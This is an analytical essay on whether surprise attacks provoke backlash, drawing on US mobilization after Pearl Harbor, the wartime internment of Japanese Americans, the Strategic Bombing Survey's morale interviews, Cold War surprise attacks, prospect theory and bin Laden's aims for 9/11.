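The fall of France started American rearmament more than a year before Pearl Harbor. In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized expanding the fleet by about 70%. The first peacetime draft in American history followed in September. Lend-Lease, which let the president supply weapons to countries fighting the Axis, became law in March 1941. That summer Roosevelt asked the armed forces what they would need to defeat Germany and its allies, and army planners estimated that the army would need almost 9 million men. The *Chicago Tribune* published the secret estimate on 4 December, three days before the attack. Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn's *The End of the Great Depression 1939–41* (2010) dates the American economy's entry into the war to June 1940.

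The carriers that later beat Japan show how much of the war effort began before the attack. In June 1944 the US Navy destroyed Japanese carrier aviation at the Battle of the Philippine Sea with fifteen carriers. Seven were large, and six of those were new *Essex*-class ships that the navy had ordered in 1940. The other eight were light carriers built on cruiser hulls, which the navy had also ordered before the attack. It began converting them to carriers only in 1942, after the attack had shown what carriers could do and left the navy short of them.

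The Treasury's spending on defence and war gives a more general picture. The figures below are rounded.

| Quarter | Spending, billion dollars | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1941, first | 1.9 | |
| 1941, second | 2.4 | 26% |
| 1941, third | 3.4 | 42% |
| 1941, fourth | 4.8 | 41% |
| 1942, first | 7.1 | 48% |
| 1942, second | 10.6 | 49% |
| 1942, third | 14.8 | 40% |
| 1942, fourth | 17.3 | 17% |

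Spending was already growing by about 40% a quarter before the attack, and it grew only a little faster for the next six months. How much of the later spending was *backlash* depends on how spending would have grown without the attack. If it had kept growing by 41% a quarter, it would have reached $4.8\times1.41^4\approx19$ billion dollars in the last quarter of 1942. That is more than the United States actually spent, so the attack would have added nothing. If it had instead kept rising by 1.4 billion dollars a quarter, as it did between the last two quarters of 1941, it would have reached $4.8+4\times1.4=10.4$ billion, and the attack would have raised spending to about 1.7 times that level.

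The second figure is probably much closer to the truth. Growth of 40% a quarter was easy while there were idle workers and factories, but by late 1941 it increasingly meant taking steel, rubber and machine tools away from civilians. Carmakers had been reluctant to give up a good year for sales and had agreed only to cut production in stages. In January 1942 the government ordered them to stop making civilian cars, and the last ones left the lines in February. The government also created a War Production Board with power over scarce materials. Without the attack, a government facing a House split 212–194 would have found these decisions very hard to make. The attack therefore probably did more to remove the limit on mobilization than to start it, which is why its effect hardly shows in the growth rate at first.

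A government that faces no opposition can also set production targets too high. In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year. Economists at the War Production Board, including Simon Kuznets, calculated that the combined military programmes exceeded what the country could produce, and that attempting them would leave factories with half-finished weapons and missing parts. The military resisted at first but accepted lower targets in the autumn.

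### Did the war make American industry more productive?

In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Alexander Field disputes the popular story that Pearl Harbor set off a miracle of production. He finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, fell between 1941 and 1945.

Field gives several reasons for the fall. Firms that had spent years learning to make cars or refrigerators had to make tanks and aircraft, and then to change the designs repeatedly. Shortages left machines and workers waiting for parts, so managers hoarded materials, which made the shortages worse. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, and the government had to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. By this account, the Japanese did much more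 economic damage in Malaya and the Indies than in Hawaii. Field also thinks much of what American industry could do in the war came from advances made in the 1930s.

Shipyards and aircraft plants did learn quickly, cutting the hours needed for each ship or bomber by half or more. Field replies that these gains started from a low level, because hardly anyone had made such products on that scale before, and that they did not make up for losses elsewhere. In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), the economist Ethan Ilzetzki finds that aircraft plants working close to capacity raised their productivity when the government ordered more. He compares plants within a single industry, so his result can be true even if manufacturing as a whole became less efficient.

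If Field is right, the United States produced so much because it used more people and machines for longer hours. It had plenty of both to spare. In 1940 about one worker in seven was still unemployed, including people in government relief jobs. The United States could draw on this latent capacity without starving its households, but the Soviet Union had no comparable reserve.

The gap with Japan therefore widened every year, as Harrison's figures show. GDP is in billions of 1990 dollars.

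| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American GDP | 943 | 1,094 | 1,235 | 1,399 | 1,499 |
| Japanese GDP | 192 | 196 | 197 | 194 | 189 |
| Ratio | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| American armed forces, millions | – | 1.6 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Japanese armed forces, millions | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

Between 1940 and 1944 the American economy grew by an amount almost three times the size of Japan's entire economy. Japan began the war with more men under arms than the United States and with six excellent fleet carriers in one force. But in 1942 Japan built 1,200 tanks and 6,300 combat aircraft, while the United States built 27,000 tanks and 24,900 combat aircraft. America sent most of its army to Europe and still overwhelmed Japan at sea.

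Harrison's 1998 comparison of the war economies puts the military share of American output at about 2% in 1940, 11% in 1941 and 42% in 1944. By the formula in the first section, the war effort rose more than sixfold from 1940 to 1941, and then by a factor of

$$\frac{1499}{1094}\times\frac{42}{11}\approx5.2$$

from 1941 to 1944. The sixfold rise is the less impressive of the two, because it started from almost nothing. Taking the share from 11% to 42% meant high taxes, rationing and the draft for millions of families, and it is here that public anger is most likely to have mattered.

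### If Japan had attacked only the British and the Dutch

In August 1941 the Japanese army favoured starting in Malaya, moving through the Indies, and attacking the Philippines last, to delay war with the United States for as long as possible. Germany had been urging Japan to take Singapore and claimed that bypassing the Philippines might keep the Americans out. The navy did not want to leave American bases beside its supply line, where they would get stronger each month. The two services compromised by attacking Malaya and the Philippines at the same time.

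At the October conference, Japanese officials again considered whether Japan could limit the war and concluded that it could not. They expected the Americans to need Southeast Asian rubber and tin and to worry about the Philippines. They also thought the American public would more readily support fighting in the Pacific than in Europe.

Even without the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt probably would have tried to enter the war. In the first days of December he told the British ambassador that Britain could count on American armed support if Japan attacked British or Dutch territory. But only Congress could declare war, and he would have had to ask it to send Americans to fight for Singapore a few weeks after the close vote on merchant ships. He might have won. About two-thirds of the public had accepted the risk of war with Japan, and a clash near the Philippines could have decided the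 question. The United States would most likely have entered the war weeks or months later, with a substantial minority opposed. Japan's November plan relied on Americans coming to see the war as meaningless, and it would have had a much better chance under those conditions than it had after Pearl Harbor.

The military case for attacking Hawaii was also weaker than the raid's success suggested. Captain Tomioka, who ran the operations section of the Naval General Staff, thought the raid unnecessary. He expected that if the Pacific Fleet came out to interfere, it would attack the Marshall Islands, where the Japanese navy was confident of beating it. The American historian Samuel Eliot Morison later called the raid strategic imbecility.

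Japan could have struck the Philippines and left Hawaii alone. It bombed the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor, destroying half of the American bombers there and three-quarters of the fighters, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. That attack alone would have brought a declaration of war. Since Japan planned to attack the Philippines anyway, the raid on Hawaii gave it a few months of naval safety and made Americans angrier, but did not bring in an enemy that would otherwise have stayed out. An attack on the Philippines alone might have caused less anger, because the islands were a distant colony due to become independent in 1946 and fewer voters had sons there, but nobody knows how much less.

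### Germany declares war

On 8 December Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war only on Japan. Polls suggest that about nine in ten Americans would have supported including Germany, but he preferred to wait, and on 11 December Germany and Italy declared war on the United States. Their pact with Japan did not oblige them to, since Japan was the attacker. But the German foreign minister had promised Japan in late November that Germany would join the war, and Hitler thought war with the United States was coming anyway and wanted his submarines free to attack American ships.

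Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman, in *Hitler's American Gamble* (2021), describe how uncertain the days between Pearl Harbor and Germany's declaration of war on the United States were for Britain. American officials held up Lend-Lease shipments because their own forces suddenly needed the weapons. If Germany had not declared war, an enraged public might have insisted on beating Japan first, and the Soviet Union would have gone into 1942 with less of the aid that may have helped it survive. American anger over Pearl Harbor was directed at Japan. It became useful against Germany because Hitler declared war before Congress had decided whether to do so.

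Japan had asked Germany to declare war on the United States because its leaders wanted American forces drawn into the Atlantic. The declaration did divide American forces between two oceans, but it also removed the last political limit on their size. Roosevelt no longer had to argue that a war in Europe was America's business.

### Who was left out of the unity

On 19 February 1942 Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove anyone it chose from military areas. The army used it to force about 120,000 people of Japanese descent out of their homes on the West Coast and into guarded camps inland. About two-thirds of them were American citizens. Many had only a few days to sell houses, farms and shops for whatever buyers would pay.

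The demand to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast took some weeks to build. In December several newspapers there had asked readers to trust their Japanese American neighbours. The mood hardened in late January, after an official inquiry into Pearl Harbor alleged that spies on Oahu had helped the attackers, without making clear that they had mostly worked from the Japanese consulate. Farmers who competed with Japanese American growers also lobbied for removal. An investigator working for Roosevelt had reported before the attack that nearly all Japanese Americans were loyal, and the government had no evidence of sabotage by any of them.

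Most of the public approved of the removal. In a March 1942 poll by the National Opinion Research Center, 93% supported moving Japanese immigrants away from the coast, and 59% supported moving American citizens of Japanese descent as well. Politicians who opposed the president on the war could still get a hearing in the autumn of 1941, but few people spoke up for those in the camps. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. In 1983 a commission set up by Congress attributed it to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership." Congress apologized in 1988 and paid $20,000 to each survivor.

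Hawaii, where the bombs had fallen, treated people of Japanese descent differently. They made up more than a third of the population and included most of the islands' carpenters, whom the army needed to repair the bases. The military governor put off Washington's requests for mass removal until they lapsed, and the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 people there. Martial law was hard on everyone in the territory, but most Japanese Americans kept their homes and went on working for the war effort.

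## Bombing surveys and the surprise attacks of the Cold War, 1945–1990

Britain and the United States bombed German and Japanese cities partly to break the will of their residents. In November 1944 the American Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what the bombing had done. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, and later went to Japan, to interview civilians.

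The bombing of Germany and Japan is the largest test so far of the belief, which Douhet helped spread, that frightened civilians will force their government to make peace. The Germans and Japanese were not victims of strategic surprise, though, since their own governments had started these wars.

### What German civilians told the Survey

For *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), the United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed 3,711 civilians in June and July 1945. They came from 34 towns, some of which had escaped bombing while others had taken almost 50,000 tons of bombs. The researchers defined morale broadly, including willingness to surrender, belief in victory, trust in leaders and a feeling that everyone carried a fair share of the burden. They also looked at behaviour, such as absence from work. One questionnaire asked people from bombed towns directly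 about the raids. The other asked about the war in general and left bombing to the end, to avoid leading the respondent.

Psychologists and social scientists read 500 of the interviews and judged that 32% of Germans had high morale at the start of the war and 6% at the end. The share with low morale rose from 17% to 78%. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost. Yet German arms production kept growing until July of that year, when it was about three times its early 1942 level.

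Germans were working less well by then, though most still turned up. In September 1944 German arms plants lost about 16% of planned hours to absence of all kinds, compared with about 7% in eleven British war plants during the bombing of spring 1941. The German figure includes leave and the British one apparently does not, so the real gap was smaller. Managers in heavily bombed cities also described slow work and loafing.

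A third outcome, besides backlash and collapse, could be called weary compliance. People stop believing in the war but keep contributing to it, a little less each month.

The Survey rejected the popular idea that bombing had stiffened German resistance. In the 500 interviews it found no case in which bombing had permanently raised someone's morale, and a temporary rise in only 2%. Much of the anger went towards the Nazi leaders. In heavily bombed towns 42% of people said their leaders had not had the people's interests at heart, compared with 31% in unbombed towns. About half of those interviewed did not blame the Allies for the raids at all, many of them because Germany had done the same first.

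Germans answering an occupying army's questions had good reasons to say that they had given up long ago and that they blamed Hitler. The Survey knew that its percentages depended on how it asked, and put more trust in comparisons between towns. The differences were surprisingly small. For example, 57% of people in bombed towns and 51% in unbombed ones had been willing to accept unconditional surrender. The Survey argued that bombing depressed everybody, because evacuees and rumours spread the news and every town expected its turn. Even in unbombed towns, 88% named bombing as the hardest thing civilians had to bear. This explanation is plausible, but if bombing affected unbombed towns almost as much as bombed ones, comparing the two cannot separate its effect from that of the retreating armies.

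The amount of bombing also affected morale less than one would expect. Morale differed most between unbombed and lightly bombed towns. Very heavy bombing did not lower it further, partly because the people with the poorest morale had already left.

About a third of Germans said they had got used to the raids, compared with roughly 70% of displaced foreign workers, many of whom Germany had brought in as forced labour. The Survey thought this was because the raids meant liberation to the workers and defeat to the Germans.

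Germans who expected defeat kept working, and the Survey attributes this mainly to terror. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. The Survey's other explanation, that Germans were obedient and loved work, is weaker, because German workers had struck and German sailors had mutinied in 1918. Harrison's model of loyalty and defection offers a better explanation, in which people who expect defeat defect only if they gain by it. The Gestapo made defection dangerous, and the Allies, who demanded unconditional surrender, offered nothing to a German who stayed at home. Germans also relied on the state for food and shelter after raids.

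### Japan in the last year of the war

The second report, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), rests on about 3,150 interviews conducted in November and December 1945 by Japanese speakers of Japanese ancestry. The interviews excluded anyone who had served in the armed forces during the war, as well as some regions, including Hokkaido and Shikoku. The sample was also unreliable on matters of fact, since it implied that bombing had killed about 900,000 people, whereas official Japanese records pointed to about 330,000.

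The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on the Pacific war found that about 10% of Japanese people thought in December 1944 that Japan could not win, and that 68% thought so just before the surrender. By then, 64% had come to feel personally unable to go on with the war. The largest group of these blamed air attack, a quarter blamed shortages of food and other goods, and fewer than a tenth blamed military defeats.

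People lost confidence in their leaders and in each other, but they did not revolt. Mostly they looked for food and somewhere safe to live. The Survey estimated that more than 8.5 million left the cities, and *The Impact of Urban Evacuation in Japan during World War II* (Plung, 2023) puts the number above 10 million. About a third of the evacuees were war workers, and few of them left because their workplace had moved. Three in five members of the labour force admitted to missing at least a day of work in the war months of 1945, and two in five missed more than fourteen days. The most committed workers missed the least, but otherwise morale had no visible connection with absence. Bombing had mainly made people less able to work, and the most common reason for absence was illness.

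Managers, professionals and officials lost hope earlier than manual workers and farmers, perhaps because they had better access to bad news. According to the Survey, the government's peace faction feared an upheaval if the war went on, and expected that a tired public would not support a military coup against surrender. Leaders' beliefs about morale therefore helped to end the war without an uprising, though how much they helped is less certain. The Survey also claimed that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. Some historians have objected that the Survey's own interrogations of Japanese officials do not support such confidence.

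### The Blitz, and resistance inside Germany

Before the war, British officials expected bombing to cause mass panic and a flood of psychiatric patients. When the raids came, the emergency centres for mental casualties closed for lack of patients. Later historians suspected that doctors had missed many cases or recorded them as physical illness. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, a re-examination of the medical evidence, finds little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but leaves open how many people had physical symptoms caused by stress.

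Two British scientists, Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, studied the effects of air raids on Birmingham and Hull. Their *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids* (1942) reported that raids had killed about 2,000 people in Birmingham, 0.2% of the population, and seriously damaged 18,000 houses. It described the effect on work and morale as low. About a week before the note's date, Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had used the same investigation to argue for bombing German housing. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than losing friends or even relatives. In letters from 1961, kept in the archive file *Casualty surveys on air raids in Birmingham and Hull*, Zuckerman and Bernal were still discussing the raids on Germany that had followed.

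That October the foreign secretary, Eden (1942), concluded in *The effects of air raids on German civilian morale* that raids had dented German morale but had weakened loyalty to the government only in the areas hit.

Far more bombs fell on Germany than on Britain, so the two are not directly comparable. But the amount of bombing can't fully explain the difference in morale if, as the Survey found, light bombing already did most of the damage to German morale. Unlike Germans bombed in 1944, the British also had some say in choosing their government and, after the summer of 1940, some evidence that their enemy could fail.

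Modern economists have looked for effects that interviews might miss. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, by Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, combines records of treason trials with data on the bombing of more than 900 German towns and cities. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Allies might have bombed rebellious towns more heavily, or less. The study therefore uses differences in bombing caused by the weather, since cloud over a target could send bombers elsewhere regardless of local politics. Towns that were bombed more because of the weather saw noticeably more opposition, and fighter pilots whose home cities had been bombed out fought less well. VoxEU's summary of the research, *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*, adds that resistance was also more likely where people could receive the BBC clearly.

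The trial data cover 640 cases and about 2,000 defendants. The court records include only resisters whom the police caught, and the police may have searched harder in bombed towns. Even twenty times as many resisters would have been a tiny fraction of the population. The research is good evidence that bombing pushed people away from the regime, and it fits the Survey's finding that very few of them could do anything about it.

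### Ten surprise attacks, a year later

After 1945 surprise attackers usually struck at armies and territory, and the wars were mostly shorter. Ten of the thirteen attacks on Gat's list of successful surprises fall between 1950 and 1990. Gat does not say whether the attackers achieved their aims, so the last column of the table applies a rule. An aim is "met" if, one year after the attack began, the attacker held what its leaders had set out to get or had secured it by agreement. It is "partly" met if the attacker had a substantial part of it but not all. The rule does not account for losses in the war or whether the gain lasted. Some codings are debatable, because leaders seldom have a single aim and sometimes expand their aims when the war goes well.

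| Attack | Attacker's aim | Victim's response | Aim after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea on South Korea, 1950 | Rule all of Korea | Fought on, with a US-led force | Not met |
| China on UN forces in Korea, 1950 | Save North Korea, then drive the UN out | Retreated, then held a line | Partly |
| Israel on Egypt, 1956 | Open the Straits of Tiran, stop raids, weaken Egypt's army | Pulled back from Sinai, kept its government | Partly |
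| China on India, 1962 | Hold disputed border land, end Indian advances | Lost the battles, then rearmed | Met |
| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | Destroy the Egyptian army in Sinai, reopen the straits | Lost Sinai, refused peace, rearmed | Met |
| Soviet Union on Czechoslovakia, 1968 | End the liberal reforms | Army stayed in barracks, civilians protested | Met |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Egypt: a foothold and negotiations. Syria: the Golan Heights | Mobilized and counter-attacked | Egypt partly, Syria not met |
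| Iraq on Iran, 1980 | Control the border waterway, weaken the new regime | Mobilized volunteers, fought for eight years | Not met |
| Argentina on the Falklands, 1982 | Sovereignty over the islands | Britain sent a fleet and retook them | Not met |
| Iraq on Kuwait, 1990 | Annex the country | Government fled, a coalition freed it | Not met |

Three attackers got what they wanted, three got part of it, and four failed. Each of the four that failed needed another country to accept a lasting loss that the country or its allies had the means to fight. China, by contrast, withdrew from much of the land it had overrun in 1962 and kept a high plateau where almost nobody lived.

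The table also separates backlash from the attacker's failure. India and Egypt both reacted strongly to being attacked, but neither reversed the result within a year. After 1962 India roughly doubled the share of its output that went to defence, but China still held the plateau. In June 1967, after Egypt lost an army in less than a week, President Nasser announced his resignation on television, then stayed when huge crowds demanded it. Egypt rebuilt its forces with Soviet help, but Israel remained on the Suez Canal.

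### Korea and NSC-68

North Korea attacked South Korea on Sunday, 25 June 1950, and took Seoul in three days. South Korean engineers blew up the main bridge over the Han River while much of their army was still north of it. At the end of June the army could account for only about 22,000 of its 98,000 men, although many of the others reappeared later.

The North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, had told Stalin that the war would take a few days and that some 200,000 Communist party members in the South would rise in support, but there was almost no uprising. Southern forces had broken most of the guerrilla movement before the war, and during the summer soldiers and police killed tens of thousands of suspected leftists, many of whom had done nothing. South Korea had also begun to let tenant farmers buy the land they worked, which may have reduced the appeal of a Communist land reform. As in the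 Soviet Union in 1941, it is hard to tell whether people acted from loyalty or fear.

South Korea would still have lost without help. President Truman ordered American air and naval support on 27 June and sent ground troops three days later. By August the defenders held only a corner of the country around the port of Pusan. In September an American landing at Inchon, near Seoul, cut the North Korean army's supply lines, and the UN forces then invaded the North. China attacked them with a large force in late November and drove them back below Seoul. From the summer of 1951 the front stayed near the old border until the armistice of July 1953.

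The attack had its largest effect in Washington. In April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze, a former vice-chairman of the Bombing Survey, had sent Truman a policy paper called NSC-68. It argued that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have enough atomic bombs to be tempted into a surprise attack on the United States, and that America should build up its armed forces quickly. It claimed that the country could afford this. By its figures, military spending took about 6% of American output, and in an emergency more than half of output could go to defence, foreign aid and investment together. This argument about latent capacity drew on the experience of the Second World War.

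NSC-68 argued for a larger budget but contained no cost estimate. Privately, some of the people who wrote it expected the programme to cost about $40 billion a year, three times the existing defence budget. Truman asked for an estimate and approved nothing. In May he told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller.

The American fiscal year then began on 1 July, so the accounts divide almost exactly at the North Korean attack.

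| Fiscal year ending in June | Defence spending, billion dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 13.7 | 5.0% |
| 1951 | 23.6 | 7.3% |
| 1952 | 46.1 | 13.2% |
| 1953 | 52.8 | 14.2% |
| 1954 | 49.3 | 13.1% |
| 1955 | 42.7 | 10.8% |

The attack destroyed no American output, and the economy grew by about a fifth between 1950 and 1953. By the formula in the first section, the war effort grew by a factor of

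$$\frac{W_{1953}}{W_{1950}}\approx1.2\times\frac{14.2}{5.0}\approx3.4.$$

This is better evidence of backlash than the spending after Pearl Harbor, because the United States had already been rearming for eighteen months before that attack. Before the Korean War, the president had said publicly that he meant to spend less. Some increase might have come anyway, since the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and Nitze's group was pressing hard for more spending. But it is hard to imagine Congress tripling the defence budget without a war. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later said that Korea had come along and saved them.

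Truman formally adopted NSC-68 that September. Much of the new money went to long-range bombers, nuclear weapons and troops in Europe, because the plan was designed to counter the Soviet Union. The attack created the political support for more spending, and the officials who had already written the plan decided how to use it. Defence spending in 1955, two years after the armistice, was still three times its 1950 level in nominal dollars.

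Public support for the Korean War fell as mobilization sped up. In August 1950 about 20% of Americans told Gallup that entering the war had been a mistake. By early 1951, after the Chinese attack, about half did.

### Egypt's limited aim in 1973

President Sadat wanted his troops to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the far side, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. He did not expect to destroy the Israeli army, but he hoped the crossing would force the United States and the Soviet Union to take up the question of Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967.

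Israel had more notice than most victims. Gat recounts that Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat, warned Israel the night before the attack, and that it began to mobilize the next morning. This was too late for the several hundred Israeli soldiers in forts along the canal, who faced an Egyptian force that soon numbered tens of thousands. An Israeli counter-attack there on 8 October failed badly.

The shock left Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, so pessimistic that on the second day he proposed a long retreat in Sinai and privately said the country's survival was at risk. Prime Minister Golda Meir and the army's chief of staff kept to a more aggressive plan. By 12 October, though, the Israeli government was willing to accept a ceasefire with the Egyptians still across the canal. Sadat refused, although accepting would have ended the war when his position was strongest.

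Instead he ordered an advance deeper into Sinai on 14 October, largely to take pressure off Syria. The tanks moved beyond the cover of their missiles, and Egypt lost about 250 of them in a day. Israeli troops then crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. An American airlift helped replace Israel's losses. By the ceasefires of late October, Israel was winning on both fronts.

Israel's response was strong by the measures used for other cases. Reservists reached their units within days, and defence spending rose from about a fifth of GDP to around 30% for several years. National unity did not last as well. Many Israelis blamed the government for the surprise, and Meir resigned in April 1974.

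Egypt nevertheless gained from the war. Under an agreement of January 1974, Israel pulled back from the canal and Egypt kept a strip on the eastern bank. In the peace treaty of 1979, Israel agreed to return the rest of Sinai. Some of these gains came from American diplomacy and Sadat's decision to make peace, neither of which a surprise attack could have guaranteed. Syria, which had wanted to take back the Golan Heights by force, recovered only a small part of them.

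Wirtz argues that weaker states that rely on surprise know the enemy could use its full power afterwards, but persuade themselves that it won't. This describes Japan in 1941 well but Sadat rather badly, because he assumed that Israel would recover and chose an aim he could still achieve if it did. It also mattered that he wanted something Israel could give up and survive, though Israelis did not know this while Egyptian divisions were crossing the canal.

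### Gambling to recover a loss

Helfstein uses "backfire" to describe the especially bloody wars that followed the most damaging surprises. He considered several strategic explanations before settling on prospect theory, which holds that a loss makes people more willing to gamble.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker has taken something worth 50 to the victim. If the victim accepts this, it loses 50 for certain. If it fights, it has a 40% chance of recovering everything and a 60% chance of losing a total of 100. The average loss from fighting is 60, so a government that simply compares averages should accept the loss of 50.

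In prospect theory, people measure losses from a reference point, here the situation before the attack, and each additional unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who developed the theory, estimated in 1992 that the pain of a loss $x$ grows in proportion to $x^{0.88}$. The sure loss then hurts by

$$50^{0.88}\approx31.3,$$

and the gamble by

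$$0.6\times100^{0.88}\approx0.6\times57.5\approx34.5.$$

The sure loss still hurts less, so the victim should still give in. The curve narrows the gap without closing it.

The theory has a second part. People do not treat a 60% chance as 60%. They give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weight as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69}+(1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}},$$

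which gives $w(0.6)\approx0.52$. The gamble now hurts by only $0.52\times57.5\approx29.8$, which is less than 31.3, and the victim fights.

The effect is limited. A victim who compared average losses would fight rather than accept a certain loss of 50 if the chance of losing 100 were below 50%. Prospect theory's value curve alone raises that limit to about 54%, and adding its weighting of probabilities raises it to about 64%. With these numbers, the theory can explain why a government takes a somewhat bad bet, but not why it would fight at a 90% risk of losing everything. The estimates also come from students choosing between sums of money, whereas cabinet members argue with each other before they decide.

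### Other explanations for bloody wars

The pattern could also result from attackers' choices. A state that expects a hard war has more reason to prepare a devastating first strike than one that expects an easy occupation. The Soviet Union, for example, did not need to destroy the Czechoslovak air force in 1968. If attackers reserve their heaviest blows for opponents who would have fought hard anyway, damaging surprises will precede bloody wars even if the damage does not make the victims more willing to fight. Wirtz's argument that weaker states favour surprise describes a different selection effect. It explains why the attackers often lose, but is less useful for explaining how many people die first.

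The stakes could produce the same pattern. When an attacker wants to abolish a state or overthrow its government, it has reason to strike as hard as it can, and the victim has little to gain by giving in. The Korean War threatened the existence of both Korean states and killed about two to three million people, most of them Koreans. The Falklands War was fought over small islands 8,000 miles from Britain and killed about 900 people. Britain went to war even though the invasion of the islands killed no British soldiers.

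A death toll also depends on whether both sides can go on fighting. Israel's air strike of June 1967 was probably the most damaging opening attack on Gat's list relative to the size of the victim's forces. The war ended in six days because Egypt had no means of continuing it. Iraq's first air raids on Iran in 1980 did little damage, and the war that followed killed several hundred thousand people. Neither case fits Helfstein's pattern if damage means the share of the victim's forces destroyed, though Helfstein may well have measured it differently. A proper test would compare wars with similar stakes that began with and without surprise, and about ten cases are too few for that.

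A victim that fights harder after a damaging attack may not be gambling. In the example, giving in meant a loss of 50 because the victim expected the attacker to stop there. If the attack convinces the victim that the attacker will come back for more, and giving in would therefore mean a loss of 70, then fighting, with an average loss of 60, is the better choice. The invasion of South Korea in June 1950 had a similar effect on American policy. American planners had thought Korea of little strategic value and had withdrawn their combat troops in 1949. Truman intervened largely because he took the invasion as a sign of what Moscow might do elsewhere, and remembered how little the democracies had done about aggression in the 1930s.

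The following winter is a better test, because the United States then suffered a heavy loss. Prospect theory predicts that American leaders would take larger risks to get back what the Chinese had taken. General MacArthur wanted to bomb China and blockade its coast, but Truman refused, gave up the aim of uniting Korea by force, and eventually dismissed him. The Americans had taken the larger gamble in October 1950, when they were winning and marched north despite Chinese warnings. The record of that year fits better with leaders revising their estimate of the enemy at each step than with leaders trying to win back a loss.

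## 9/11: a united public without an industrial mobilization

Al-Qaeda, a network of Islamist militants, carried out the attack of 11 September 2001. The surprise attacks of the Cold War had come from states, whose armies the victims could fight, but al-Qaeda had no territory of its own and was based in Afghanistan as a guest of the Taliban government. Nineteen of its members hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died.

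Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that the attack cost the city $33–36 billion through June 2002, counting lost earnings, destroyed property and the clean-up. That was about a third of 1% of American output. As at Pearl Harbor, the attack left almost all of the country's resources intact.

The US government knew before the attacks that al-Qaeda was a threat, but not when, where or how it would strike. According to *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, the CIA director, George Tenet, testified in February 2001 that al-Qaeda posed "the most immediate and serious threat" to the United States.

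### What bin Laden expected

Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's Saudi leader, may have thought that the shock would make the Americans leave the Muslim world, or he may have wanted to draw them into a long war there and exhaust them.

The best evidence for the first reading is the files that American commandos took from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, when they killed him in 2011. Nelly Lahoud, a scholar who went through nearly 6,000 pages of al-Qaeda's internal communications, writes in *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success* (2021) that bin Laden saw the attack as the start of a revolutionary campaign. He thought a "decisive blow" would force the United States to withdraw its troops from Muslim-majority states, and jihadis could then fight the local autocrats on equal terms. In notes from 2002 that Lahoud also cites, bin Laden dated his decision to late October 2000, within weeks of al-Qaeda's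 bombing of the destroyer *Cole* in Yemen, and described the aim as destroying "the myth of American invincibility." Lahoud told CBS News that bin Laden expected Americans to take to the streets as they had during the Vietnam War (*Documents reveal bin Laden's bid for American support*).

Bin Laden had precedents, as Japan's leaders had in 1941. In 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and the United States pulled its troops out of Lebanon within months. The journalist Peter Bergen writes that this bombing was very much on bin Laden's mind. According to the 9/11 Commission's *9/11 Report*, he also cited the American departure from Somalia and the Soviet one from Afghanistan. But these were all distant commitments that the public at home could give up without feeling less safe, so they gave him no evidence of how Americans would react to mass murder in New York.

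Some of bin Laden's colleagues had a better idea of how the United States would respond. In July 2001 Saif al-Adel, a senior military commander, and Abu Hafs the Mauritanian, the group's religious adviser, told him they opposed attacking the United States, partly because they feared the American response. In late August most of al-Qaeda's ruling council reportedly objected too, but he went ahead. The 9/11 Commission relied heavily on the interrogation of prisoners for this account and warned that it was probably incomplete. According to the same sources, bin Laden also had more modest hopes, including more donations and more volunteers for suicide missions, which he could expect whether the Americans withdrew or invaded.

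The second reading comes mainly from bin Laden. In a video released on 29 October 2004, days before an American presidential election, he said that it had been easy "to provoke and bait this administration" and that al-Qaeda was "bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy," as the Afghan fighters had done to the Soviet Union. He said the attack had cost al-Qaeda $500,000 and America more than $500 billion, so every al-Qaeda dollar had defeated a million. The translation appears in CESNUR's *Full Text of Osama bin Laden's Remarks on Videotape* (2004). In a 2005 interview quoted in Hot Air's *9/11* (2016), Saif al-Adel similarly presented the invasion of Afghanistan as a mistake that al-Qaeda had provoked, though he had opposed the attack in 2001 because he feared an American response.

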